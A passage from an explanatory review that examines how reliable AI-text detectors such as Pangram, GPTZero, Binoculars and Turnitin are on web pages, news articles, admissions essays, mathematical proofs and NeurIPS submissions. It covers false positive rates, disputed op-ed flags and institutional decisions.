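The October 2026 web study applies the same idea more carefully and on a larger scale. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran the open Pangram model on every page and Binoculars on pages that contained English.

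Each detector's threshold had been set to flag 1 percent of human texts in a benchmark. But on web pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. These were almost certainly false positives. In a sample of the same pages, Pangram 4 flagged none of those that the open model had flagged.

The choice of false positive rate can greatly change the estimated prevalence of AI text. Suppose the open model, with a detection rate of 72.5 percent, flagged 40 percent of a set of recent bilingual pages. The benchmark's false positive rate of 1 percent would give an estimated prevalence of 55 percent, while the rate measured on older web pages would give 26 percent. If the model flagged only 25 percent of the pages, the second calculation would give minus 8 percent. A negative result means that the false positive rate is wrong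 for those pages or that the sample is too small.

The open model's detection rate was 89.9 percent on fully AI-generated English benchmark texts, but some of these came from the same dataset as its training texts. Excluding texts from that dataset lowered the rate to 72.5 percent. Using the higher rate would have made the estimated prevalence about 20 percent too low.

Because error rates varied so much between pages, the researchers used a statistical model instead of one formula for the whole web. The model let the false positive rate vary with language, page length, domain type and how central the domain is in the web's network of links. They estimated that 23.6 percent of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95 percent interval from 22.9 to 24.4 percent.

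That interval is too narrow to cover all the uncertainty. The false positive rates come from pages at least four years older than the latest ones, and nobody has a large sample of 2026 web pages known to be human-written. If the detectors flag more pages now, AI text may have become more common, or human-written pages may have changed in ways that cause more false flags. The flag rate alone can't separate these explanations. The researchers tested several assumptions about how the error rates may have changed after 2021.

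| Assumption about the error rates after 2021 | Estimated prevalence in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| They changed once (main estimate) | 23.6% |
| They changed once, with other model settings | 22.3–24.2% |
| They didn't change | 27.7% |
| False positive rates could keep changing (pilot on a smaller sample) | 9–22% |

The data fit the third assumption much worse than the first, but the pilot couldn't distinguish a single change from continuing changes. The estimates in the last row also imply that AI text became less common late in the period, which is hard to believe. Still, the headline figure depends on assuming that the false positive rates changed only once.

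The correction also becomes unstable when a detector flags AI and human texts at similar rates, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Binoculars caught 34 to 73 percent of AI text in the benchmarks, but the model's estimate of its initial detection rate on web pages was within about 6 percentage points of its false positive rate. Binoculars alone therefore could not have measured the prevalence of AI text on those pages.

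In recent snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the texts that the open Pangram model flagged. Either most of the Pangram model's flags were wrong or Binoculars missed most of the AI text. The second is more likely, because Binoculars also missed most of the recent LLM text in Adam and colleagues' test.

Estimates for other languages are less reliable than those for English. The open model's detection rate for those languages comes from a benchmark of text from 2023-era LLMs, and the model missed most of that text. More than half of the non-English pages were also in languages that no validation set covered. Depending on the model settings, the estimate for non-English pages ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 percent, while the estimate for English-only pages stayed between 32.2 and 33.6 percent.

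Differences between types of website were more stable. In all 15 versions of the model that allowed a single change in error rates and a trend over time, .com pages had the highest estimated prevalence of AI text, at 28 to 31 percent, and .gov and .edu pages had the lowest, at about 6 percent. But the model assumed that any change in the false positive rate was similar across types of website. If human-written commercial pages have come to resemble AI text more than human-written government pages have, the true gap is smaller than estimated.

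## How reliable are detectors on journalism?

Most of the evidence on journalism comes from one large study, an audit of American newspapers that relied on Pangram. It shows how often Pangram flags news articles but can't show directly how often those flags are right, because the researchers had no independent record of who wrote the articles.

### The newspaper audit

Jenna Russell of the University of Maryland led the audit, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. It first appeared in 2025, and ACL, a major computational linguistics conference, published it in 2026. Four of the seven authors work for Pangram.

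The researchers collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram 2 labelled 17,059 of them (9.1 percent) as AI-generated or mixed. They also collected 44,803 opinion pieces that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between August 2022 and September 2025. Pangram labelled 0.11 percent of these as AI-generated and 0.85 percent as mixed.

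Pangram flagged 9.1 percent of the sample, but the University of Maryland's announcement, *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, said that over 9 percent of "all news in U.S. newspapers" contains AI text. The sample also excluded about three quarters of the 6,175 newspaper websites the researchers started with, because they were unreachable or had no working news feed.

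To check Pangram's labels, the researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 98.0 percent of the first group and 78.4 percent of the second. (A footnote gives 98.4 percent for the first group, but the table of counts has 490 out of 500, which also matches the overall agreement of 88.2 percent.)

Differences in how the two detectors treat mixed text, which Russell and her colleagues suggest as the explanation, are unlikely to be the main reason for the 108 disagreements in the second group. They counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI, so GPTZero must have labelled all 108 articles human. GPTZero may be worse than Pangram at catching AI-edited text, as it was in Karr and colleagues' test. If Pangram was instead wrong about all 108, and equally often wrong about the other articles it labelled AI-generated,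 its false positive rate on news would be about 1.2 percent.

### How many of the flags could be errors?

The audit cites Pangram's own false positive rate for news, 0.001 percent, but other sources give higher rates. The table shows how many false flags each rate would produce if people had written every article. That assumption slightly overstates the number of false flags.

| False positive rate | Where it comes from | False flags in 186,507 news articles | False flags in 44,803 opinion pieces |
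|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Pangram, 2025 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.03% | Pangram 3.3 model card | 56 | 13 |
| 0.08% | Jabarian and Imas | 149 | 36 |
| 0.12% | The audit's opinion pieces from 2022 | 215 | 52 |

The estimated share of AI articles in news hardly depends on which false positive rate is right. At 0.08 percent, fewer than 1 in 100 of the 17,059 flags would be wrong. Jabarian and Imas had only 300 news passages, so the true rate could be nearer 1 percent, but that would lower the estimate only from 9.1 to about 8.2 percent. The false positive rate would have to be about 4.8 percent to halve the estimate. Pangram also misses some AI text, and correcting for that would raise the estimate.

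The fourth rate is the most useful because it comes from the same newspapers and the same version of Pangram. Pangram flagged 5 of 4,344 opinion pieces from the last months of 2022, most of which came out before ChatGPT. With so few flags, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.27 percent.

*The Opinion Section has an AI Problem*, an article in the student newspaper The Amherst Student, reports a similar comparison. Pangram gave 3 of the newspaper's 997 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT an AI likelihood above 10 percent, compared with 93 pieces (25.7 percent) since then. That threshold is much lower than the one for an "AI" label, so these figures can't be compared directly with the audit's.

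At a false positive rate of 0.12 percent, about 9 of the 267 opinion pieces that Pangram flagged in 2025 would be errors. In 2023 and 2024 it flagged about 160 of roughly 32,500 pieces, and about 37 of those flags would be errors. Precision was lower in those years because AI text was rarer.

The audit also reports that AI use in opinion pieces rose about 25-fold between 2022 and 2025. All five flags from 2022 could be errors, so that ratio means little. The increase of about three percentage points is much more reliable.

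### Only 49 opinion pieces were labelled fully AI-generated

About 49 opinion pieces, or 0.11 percent, were labeled "AI-generated." The 36 false flags in the table suggest that most of these labels could be errors. At Pangram's false-flag rate of 0.001 percent, probably none would be.

But this comparison is valid only if the rates count the same labels as errors, and they don't seem to. The 0.08 percent depends on thresholds that Jabarian and Imas fitted to their own passages, and it falls to zero at a fixed threshold of 0.5, so it probably overstates how often Pangram labels a human article fully AI-generated. The audit's 0.12 percent also counts mixed labels, so its 52 expected errors should be compared with all 430 or so flagged opinion pieces, not with the 49. Pangram didn't specify in its 2025 list which labels it counted as errors.

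Even if none of the five flags from 2022 was an "AI-generated" label, the upper limit on the rate of false "AI-generated" labels would be 0.07 percent, enough to account for about 31 of the 49. The number of fully AI-generated opinion pieces is therefore very uncertain. Counting those labels by year would help, because errors should be spread across all the years and real AI use concentrated in the later ones.

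By 2026 the AI label had become much more common. For *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026), the news site Semafor ran 310 guest essays from the same three newspapers through Pangram, which labelled 10 as AI and another 40 as partly AI. At a false positive rate of 0.08 percent, about 0.25 false flags would be expected in 310 essays. Errors alone could produce 10 only if the rate were around 3 percent.

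### The same op-eds, scanned again

An early version of the audit named the writers of 19 flagged op-eds. In 2026 James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal rechecked three of the newspaper's pieces that the researchers had listed as AI-generated. Requarth quotes the results.

| Author | Label in the paper | Label in the researchers' online database | Taranto's scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum | AI-generated | Mixed | 100% human |
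| Spencer | AI-generated | AI | 44% AI, 56% human |
| Saphier | AI-generated | Mixed | 100% AI |

Taranto wrote that these inconsistencies were enough to discredit any accusation based on Pangram.

Different versions of Pangram probably explain much of the disagreement. The audit's statistics come from Pangram 2, but the researchers note that their examples may reflect newer versions. Taranto used the free website, probably with Pangram 3.2, which was released in February 2026. If the site still labeled lightly assisted text as human, text with some light AI editing could have been rated "100% human".

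A new version can explain why a label changed, but it doesn't show which label was right. The writers' own accounts provide some evidence. Blum told Taranto that he checks his grammar with ChatGPT but doesn't paste its output into his drafts. Saphier said she had sometimes pasted in AI-edited text but had since stopped. Spencer said he doesn't use AI at all, though friends comment on his drafts. Taranto's scans fit the first two accounts but not Spencer's. Writers have a reason to play down their AI use, so none of these accounts is conclusive.

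The current version of the audit replaces the op-ed writers' names with their professions, and its table includes only op-eds that received the same label from Pangram 2 and 3.2. Seven of the original 19 remain, including Saphier's but not Blum's or Spencer's. The researchers don't give a reason for each removal, so the 12 removals don't show that 12 labels changed. The audit's overall figures still come from version 2, and the researchers don't report how they would change with version 3.2.

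Later cases suggest that a detector can correctly flag AI use but overstate its extent. In NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller admits using AI for his op-ed but denies that it wrote "the whole thing" and says he rejected many of its suggestions. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, told Albergotti that he had based a Washington Post essay on his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. Pangram rated both pieces 100 percent AI.

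The programmer Armin Ronacher describes the same experience in *Interpreting Pangram* (2026). He writes that people who use an LLM as a writing assistant will probably find that Pangram rates their posts as 100 percent AI, even when the posts don't feel that way to them. The rating could be a detector error, but writers may also underestimate how many sentences the assistant reworded.

### deBoer's essay

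Freddie deBoer's case is harder to explain, because he says he used no AI. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, he writes that a reader accused him in July 2026 of using AI for part of a year-old essay. Pangram rated that section, about 300 words long, 100 percent AI with high confidence. When deBoer entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram rated it 100 percent human, also with high confidence. He then split the section into smaller pieces, and Pangram rated some of them 100 percent human.

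Pangram had a different amount of context in each of these three scans. When it scanned the full essay, it could evaluate the disputed sentences in the same window as the text around them. The separate scan didn't include that surrounding text. Splitting the section further changed the context again and left Pangram less text to judge.

This explains how the results can differ, but they still contradict each other. If an AI had written the section, about 6 percent of the essay would be AI text, and "100% human" would be wrong. If deBoer wrote it, the flag was a false positive. Pangram's confidence label was therefore misleading in at least one scan.

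If deBoer's account is right, the scan with the most context was correct. That would be a reason to scan whole documents, but AI text can also go undetected in long documents. deBoer reports that he could put AI-generated passages into human writing and have Pangram rate everything as human, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. If this happens often, the audit's count of mixed articles is too low.

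How the reader found the passage also matters. A blogger with 600 essays of 5,000 words each has published about 10,000 passages of 300 words. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag one of these on average. Someone who runs a whole archive through a detector and reports only the flagged passage can therefore be reporting an error, even if the detector is very accurate.

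In EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text* (December 2026), Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says the hardest texts for the detector are those that combine AI material with human revisions. That could apply to some of the disputed op-eds, but it doesn't explain the result for deBoer's section, because Spero also says Pangram expects text written without any AI to be rated 100 percent human.

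### Requarth's criticism and his correction

Tim Requarth, who teaches at New York University, cited Taranto's results in a broader criticism of Pangram in 2026. He thought the newspaper study credibly measured overall trends but objected to using the same detector against individual writers. Russell had told Taranto that the researchers reported trends and accused nobody. Requarth replied that this was hard to believe when their paper had a table with "AI-generated" next to people's names.

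He also saw a conflict of interest, because Pangram's employees had helped write a study that alarmed publishers, and Pangram sells those publishers a detector. Meanwhile, Spero was using the detector to accuse journalists publicly. In one post, Spero said he had scanned 871 articles by a Guardian journalist from the previous six years, and that Pangram had classified nine from two weeks in February as fully AI-generated.

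A long record like that is better evidence than a single flagged article because it shows whether the detector also flagged the writer's older work. But it doesn't show how the journalist used AI, or whether an editor used it. Requarth pointed out that the company's 2024 technical report, which Spero co-wrote, strongly discouraged using the detector as the only evidence of academic misconduct.

Requarth's argument rested partly on a proof he cited that even the best possible detector becomes less accurate as AI and human writing become more alike, until it can do no better than guess. The proof sets a limit on accuracy but doesn't show how close current detectors are to it. Pangram's results on ordinary chatbot prose suggest that AI and human writing are still easy to tell apart, although the results on style imitation show that the difference can shrink.

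On 17 April 2026 Requarth added a correction at the top of his article and changed its title. After arguing with Spero on social media, he had reread the research and spoken to independent computer scientists. He wrote that he "got this partly wrong" and that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text from major models, even when the text is short. He withdrew his claim that detection is useful only for studying large groups of texts. But he still thought companies understate errors in real-world use, and still objected to Spero's public accusations.

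Requarth's correction agrees with most independent tests. It doesn't resolve the disputes over the op-eds, because it is about fully AI-generated text, and the writers who admitted using AI described it as an editor or assistant.

### What is different about news text?

Some features of news could make detectors less reliable than they are on other writing. The audit tested several of them, but not all.

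**House style.** Newspapers have rules for wording and structure, and a detector might misclassify the resulting uniform prose as AI-generated. The results for the 2022 opinion pieces make a large effect unlikely at the three national papers. The researchers also collected about 20,000 articles by ten reporters, chosen because each had at least three flagged articles in 2025. Nine of the ten had at least ten years' experience. Pangram flagged almost none of the articles they wrote before ChatGPT's release, but 15.7 percent of those from 2023 and 40.4 percent of those from 2025.

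Their personal styles therefore probably didn't cause the flags, unless those styles changed after 2022 or Pangram had trained on the older articles. Whitcomb reports a similar result for the *Pan African Review*. None of these tests covers the house styles of the other 1,500 or so papers in the audit.

**Templates.** Weather reports had the highest average AI likelihood of any topic, 27.7 percent. Much of this is probably real AI use. Advance Publications, where Pangram flagged 74.4 percent of weather articles, discloses that it uses AI for some of them. But newspapers used simpler software to fill in weather templates before ChatGPT, and Pangram might flag that text too.

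Pangram also flagged 27.4 percent of obituaries at Adams Publishing Group, compared with under 2 percent of the company's articles overall. The researchers suggest that some families write obituaries with AI. That is plausible, but obituaries are also formulaic, which may cause false positives. Running the detector on obituaries and weather reports from before 2022 would show how often the format alone triggers a flag.

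The researchers tried to test whether Pangram is more prone to flag some topics than others. They found no significant differences between topics in opinion pieces from 2022 but clear differences in those from 2025, and concluded that real AI use probably explains the pattern. The 2022 test is weak, however, because it had only five flagged articles. It also covered opinion pieces, which rarely use templates.

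**Translation.** Pangram flagged 8.0 percent of the English articles and 31.0 percent of those in other languages. To test whether machine translation could cause this difference, the researchers took 100 English articles with each of Pangram's three labels and had GPT-4.1 translate them into 12 languages. The table shows how the flags changed in five of those languages.

| Language | Human-labelled articles flagged after translation (out of 100) | Flagged articles labelled human after translation (out of 200) |
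|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4 | 32 |
| Portuguese | 7 | 27 |
| Vietnamese | 10 | 66 |
| Chinese | 14 | 37 |
| Japanese | 28 | 25 |

In most languages, translation hid AI text more often than it caused false flags. About 80 percent of the non-English articles were in Spanish, where Pangram flagged 4 of the 100 translated human articles. Translating human articles with GPT-4.1 therefore can't explain most of the 31 percent, though other translation systems could have a different effect. Whether the four flags are errors depends on how AI text is defined, since GPT-4.1 generated every word of the Spanish text.

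**Quotations.** A reporter who doesn't use AI may still quote a press release that a company wrote with it. The researchers scored long quotations separately. Among articles with long quotations, 3.4 percent of those labelled human and 23.9 percent of those flagged as AI contained at least one AI-flagged quotation. Quoted AI text could therefore produce some mixed labels on articles whose reporters never used AI, but the audit doesn't measure how many.

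**Syndication.** Many newspapers publish the same story from a news agency. The audit found 4,030 copies of Associated Press stories in groups of identical or very similar articles. If Pangram wrongly flags one of these stories, the mistake counts once for each newspaper in the sample that ran it. The 186,507 articles therefore provide less independent evidence than 186,507 different stories would.

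Several people may work on an article before publication, and any of them could use AI or rewrite text that came from it. Schnell's essay went through several rounds of editing at The Washington Post, yet Pangram rated it 100 percent AI. One case can't show how editing usually affects the score. The audit compares published articles, not drafts, so it can't separate a reporter's use of AI from an editor's.

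Some writers also rewrite their own sentences, hoping Pangram will classify them as human. The Week quotes one of them, Alex Kirshner. If many journalists do this, a low flag rate on published articles will underestimate how often Pangram wrongly flags their unedited drafts.

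## How reliable are detectors on student and scientific writing?

Universities keep essays that students submitted before ChatGPT existed, so they can test a detector on the kind of text they want to check. In September 2026, researchers at Harvard and New York University reported a large test of this kind in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*.

### False positives on admissions essays

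The study covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote about five essays of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers counted every AI label on essays from 2020 to 2022 as an error. Judging by the published standard errors, about 19,000 essays came from those years.

The researchers used GPTZero 3.9, which gives each label a confidence level of low, medium or high, and Pangram 3.1, which gives no confidence level for whole documents. The table shows how the false positive rate depends on which labels count as a flag.

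| Labels counted as a flag | Essays, 2020 | Essays, 2021 | Essays, 2022 | Applicants, 2020 | Applicants, 2021 | Applicants, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: AI, high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero: AI, any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| GPTZero: AI or mixed, high confidence | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| GPTZero: AI or mixed, any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
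| Pangram: AI | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Pangram: AI or mixed | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

The applicant columns give the share of people with at least one flagged essay. If the programme had treated Pangram's "mixed" label as evidence of cheating in 2022, it would have suspected about one in eight applicants, none of whom could have used ChatGPT for more than a day. If it had counted only the "AI" label, it would have suspected one in 200. For their main results, the researchers used only the labels that flagged fewer than 1 percent of these applicants on average, which were Pangram's "AI" and GPTZero's high-confidence "AI".

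Pangram's false flags were spread across almost as many applicants as they would be if its errors were independent, which suggests that the same few people don't get most of them, as Liam Dugan suspects they do. With independent errors, the 2022 rate of 2.8 percent of essays would have left 13.2 percent of applicants with at least one flagged essay. The measured share was 11.9 percent, so most flagged applicants had only one. The 2020 and 2021 results were similarly close. This applies mainly to "mixed" labels, since false "AI" labels were too rare to show a pattern.

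The share of essays that Pangram labeled "AI or mixed" rose from 1.6 percent in 2021 to 2.8 percent in 2022, too large an increase to be chance. Some applicants may have used earlier AI writing tools, in which case some of the flags were correct. The applicants or their essays may also have changed in other ways. A baseline from a single year can therefore be misleading.

By 2025, GPTZero gave 29.4 percent of essays a high-confidence "AI" label, and 56 percent of applicants had submitted at least one such essay. At GPTZero's 2022 false positive rate of 0.3 percent, about 1 in 100 of those flagged essays would be human-written. Pangram's broader count, of essays labelled AI or mixed, was less reliable in 2023, when AI use was rarer. It included 27.5 percent of essays that year, and at Pangram's own 2022 false positive rate, up to a tenth of those labels would be wrong.

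Old essays can't be used to measure how much AI text a detector misses. In the most recent change, from 2024 to 2025, the share of essays that GPTZero labelled AI or mixed rose from 45.4 to 53.7 percent, while the share that Pangram labelled this way fell from 40.7 to 34.5 percent. Pangram 3.1 may have missed text from newer models, but the study can't test this because it has no record of how applicants wrote their essays.

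### Why a university should test its own old essays

A detector maker's corpus may contain student essays, but it probably lacks answers to the same questions from similar students, as well as the clutter in real submissions. The admissions researchers removed headers and essay questions from the files before scoring them, which changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else. Those 865 are about 2.3 percent of all the essays, far more than the false positive rate for "AI" labels. Some of them may have contained AI text, but a university that uploads files without cleaning them can't assume that the rates in the table apply.

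Private essays are also less likely to be in the detector's training data. A local test measures the detector that the university uses, which matters because detectors differ so much. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), different detectors flagged between 0.2 and 100 percent of the same academic texts, written by non-native English writers between 2018 and 2022. The admissions study found no sign that GPTZero's false positive rate was higher for international applicants.

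In *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, the researchers first tested GPTZero on texts of known origin. They planned to run it on real applications only if its estimated probability of human authorship differed by more than 0.5 between the human and AI texts.

A department can roughly estimate a detector's false positive rate even from a small archive of old essays. If the detector flags none of 300 essays, the department can rule out a rate above 1 percent but not a rate of 0.5 percent.

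### Turnitin and its competitors on texts of known origin

In June 2026 Times Higher Education reported a test of Turnitin by Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University who also founded an AI company. Atamhenwan submitted 81 essays, ranging from entirely human-written to entirely written by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. Turnitin flagged only essays that contained AI text.

Turnitin was worse at estimating how much of an essay an AI had written. Its score was often too high when an AI had written 15 to 40 percent of the words, and consistently too low when an AI had written 70 to 100 percent. The test is also too small to confirm a false positive rate under 1 percent. Even if people had written all 81 essays and Turnitin had flagged none, the upper limit on that rate would be 3.7 percent.

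Another test compared four detectors on 160 papers, with 40 each of human, fully AI, hybrid and disguised papers. The human papers were graduate theses from before ChatGPT. ChatGPT's Deep Research tool wrote the fully AI papers. The hybrid papers combined human sections with sections by GPT-4o. The disguised papers were hybrids whose AI sections had been rewritten with a further prompt to sound like a student's work. The table gives the average percentage of AI text that each detector reported.

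| Kind of paper | True AI share | Turnitin | GPTZero | Copyleaks | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully AI | 100% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 14.0% | 85.7% |
| Hybrid | 46.3% | 33.9% | 21.9% | 23.2% | 45.5% |
| Disguised | 44.8% | 35.3% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 43.6% |
| Human | 0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Turnitin's averages leave out 35 papers because the researchers treated asterisks as missing results. Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a number when it finds between 1 and 19 percent AI text. Of the 40 fully AI papers, 21 received 0 percent and 19 received an asterisk, so Turnitin missed all 40 by its own reporting rule. Even if all 19 had scored 19 percent, the average for the 40 papers would be only 9 percent.

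Leaving out papers marked with an asterisk improved Turnitin's other results. Seven hybrid papers got an asterisk, and including them would lower the hybrid average from 33.9 percent to between 28 and 31 percent. Three of the 40 human theses also got an asterisk, which means Turnitin detected some AI text in them. They aren't false positives under Turnitin's definition, but the false positive rate would be 7.5 percent if any sign of AI counted.

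Three of the detectors reported less AI text in the fully AI papers than in the hybrids. The most likely reason is that the AI text in the two groups came from different tools. Deep Research was newer, and its long reports may have differed from the ChatGPT text that these detectors were trained to recognise. In Atamhenwan's test, by contrast, Turnitin's scores generally rose with the amount of AI text.

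The scores may not all measure the same thing, either. GPTZero gave every human thesis between 1 and 5 percent, which looks more like a probability than a share of the text. If so, a score of 22 percent on a half-AI paper isn't necessarily an underestimate. Pangram's average scores came closest to the true shares, but it made large errors on individual papers, with scores for the fully AI papers ranging from 33 to 99.9 percent.

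### What Turnitin claims

Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, puts the false positive rate at under 1 percent for documents in which the detector finds at least 20 percent AI text, and at around 4 percent for single sentences. At 4 percent, a human-written essay of 50 sentences would have two sentences highlighted as AI on average. She also describes the 4 percent as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written, which is the base-rate fallacy.

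According to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, the company replaced scores below 20 percent with an asterisk in July 2024 to avoid false positives, where the detector flags human writing as AI-generated. In 2023 it had found that these errors were more common in the first and last few sentences of a document, where people often write generic introductions and conclusions.

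The tests on human writing are consistent with Turnitin's claim, but they are too small to confirm it. The low scores on AI text don't contradict it, because Turnitin chose to miss some AI writing to protect students. Josh Johnston, its vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education that this trade-off is a core design principle. But the claim doesn't cover how much AI text Turnitin misses, and it missed all the AI text in the Deep Research papers.

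Turnitin may have improved since then. It updated its English detector in October 2025 and February 2026 to catch more AI text, but the release notes give no figure for the increase. Old reports keep their scores unless someone resubmits the essay, so two students who submitted identical text, one in January 2026 and the other in March, could have received different scores.

Results on essays also don't carry over to every assignment. *Trusting AI to Detect AI* tested 13 detectors on more than 280,000 samples of student work. The detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and engineering code. The researchers also found a bias against science and engineering students, which they attribute to technical writing being formulaic.

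### Why mathematical proofs are harder

Mathematical proofs are especially formulaic. Many mathematicians would begin a proof about a continuous function with "Let ε > 0. Then there exists δ > 0 such that". The subject determines much of the wording, so a detector has fewer of the writer's own choices to analyze.

*SnapJudge* (Huang et al., October 2026) measured how much this matters by testing Pangram 4 on proofs by five leading AI models, each filling a gap in a human-written paper. The table shows how many proofs Pangram detected in each of three file formats.

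| Format of the proof | Pangram 4's own labels | Threshold reset to 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX source | 36.3% | 87.5% |
| Text extracted from a PDF | 32.4% | 65.6% |
| Text recognised from an image of the page | 25.0% | 50.0% |

LaTeX source records how the writer typed each formula, including which of several commands they chose for the same symbol. Extracting plain text from a PDF loses much of this information. The raised 2 in x² can become an ordinary 2, and the top and bottom of a fraction can end up as separate fragments. Text recognition preserves more of the mathematics but can add symbols that AI models often use. Human passages then look more like AI text, so the threshold has to be higher to avoid flagging them, and the detector catches less AI text.

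Formulas contain evidence of who wrote them. When Huang and colleagues removed the mathematics from their passages, the detection rate of their LaTeX detector fell sharply. With the formulas included, it caught 93.8 percent of the proofs, and SnapJudge, their detector that works from a picture of the page, caught 91.8 percent. Both had trained on passages of the same kind, which gave them an advantage over Pangram, whose makers leave mathematical prompts out of their evaluation. Pangram's low detection rate is therefore probably due more to its training than to a limit on what anyone can detect in a proof.

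A few unusual passages could change the reset threshold considerably, because a 0.1 percent false positive rate allows only three errors on the 3,000 human passages in the Pangram test. A journal that uses Pangram's own labels would catch only about a third of the AI-written proofs. To catch more, it would have to choose a threshold using its own older papers.

SnapJudge's flags also need careful interpretation. Even with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.005 percent, the study's binary detectors flagged 17 to 42 percent of peer reviews that people had written and an AI had polished. Huang and colleagues have since trained versions with a separate category for polished text.

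### How NeurIPS rejected 178 papers

Pangram rarely flags ordinary scientific prose written by humans. Nakajima and Mizuno found this when they tested it on old abstracts, as did Karr and colleagues. The journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions.

The AI conference NeurIPS (2026) went further and used Pangram to reject papers. Its position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs ran Pangram 3.3.2 on 969 submissions.

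Pangram normally divides a document into windows of 250 to 350 words. The chairs counted a window as AI-generated if its probability was above 0.75, and scored each paper by the share of its windows that were counted. With the normal windows, 28.2 percent of the papers scored 1.0. A window can be labeled AI-generated when an AI wrote only part of it, so the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 0.9 then fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent.

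| Score | Further condition | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | None | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 0.8 | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another rejected paper | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 0.5 | The author declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors provided evidence |

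In one of several checks, the chairs ran the detector on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness in computing held before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 0.5 or more. This puts the upper limit on the false positive rate at about 1.9 percent, or 18 of 969 papers. The true rate is probably much lower, because the detector has to misclassify most of a paper's windows before the paper scores that high. But the published FAccT results use the normal windows, while the decisions used the shorter ones. Pangram may also have trained on these public papers.

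The other tests were very small. With the shorter windows, all 10 ChatGPT-generated papers scored at least 0.7, but only seven reached 0.9. The chairs also had GPT-5.5 edit 10 old passages in ways the policy allowed and in ways it prohibited. Pangram flagged none of the permitted versions, but zero flags on 10 passages are compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram 3.2 flagged 64 percent of old abstracts after Gemini had rewritten them to "sound better". That study used a lower threshold and a broader prompt, but it shows that the flag rate depends heavily on what an author asks the AI to do.

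Some of the additional conditions are weaker evidence than they appear. A second flagged paper may add little evidence against an author, because the same writing style can cause both errors. Spero's advice on students who are flagged repeatedly has the same weakness. The rule for undeclared AI use could also harm honest authors. Someone who used no AI and truthfully said so would be rejected if a detector wrongly gave their paper a score of 0.5, normally without an appeal. An author who declared AI use and scored 0.85 could appeal, unless another condition applied.

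The 123 authors given a chance to respond had until 15 June to provide a version history that included a version from before they used AI, one from just after the largest AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI hadn't added new substance and that a person had checked its edits. NeurIPS said it would consider well-justified equivalents. The chairs put the burden of proof on authors because reviewers would otherwise have to verify text that the authors might not have checked.

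### Why some universities switched detection off

A rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere, while a student found guilty of misconduct may fail a course or lose a degree. Several universities have decided that a detector isn't good enough evidence for a misconduct finding. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes statements against detection from Yale and Cornell, and reports that Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026.

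Washington State's memo says its detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. Assuming a false positive rate of 1 percent, the university estimated that almost 1,500 flags were likely wrong. Vanderbilt used the same rate in 2023 to estimate 750 wrong flags from 75,000 papers. Both estimates also assume that people wrote every paper. At 0.1 percent, the highest yearly rate for Pangram's "AI" label on the admissions essays, Washington State would have had about 150 wrong flags.

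The university's disciplinary record is stronger evidence of a problem. Its hearing boards found students "not responsible" in a third of the AI cases they decided from 2023 to 2025, because the detector's result was the only evidence. The university had put these students through hearings without enough evidence to decide their cases, though the detector wasn't necessarily wrong about them.

Universities can also get into trouble for failing to check their detectors. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), an article from a British think tank, describes a complaint that the student ombudsman for England and Wales partly upheld. The university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers of English.

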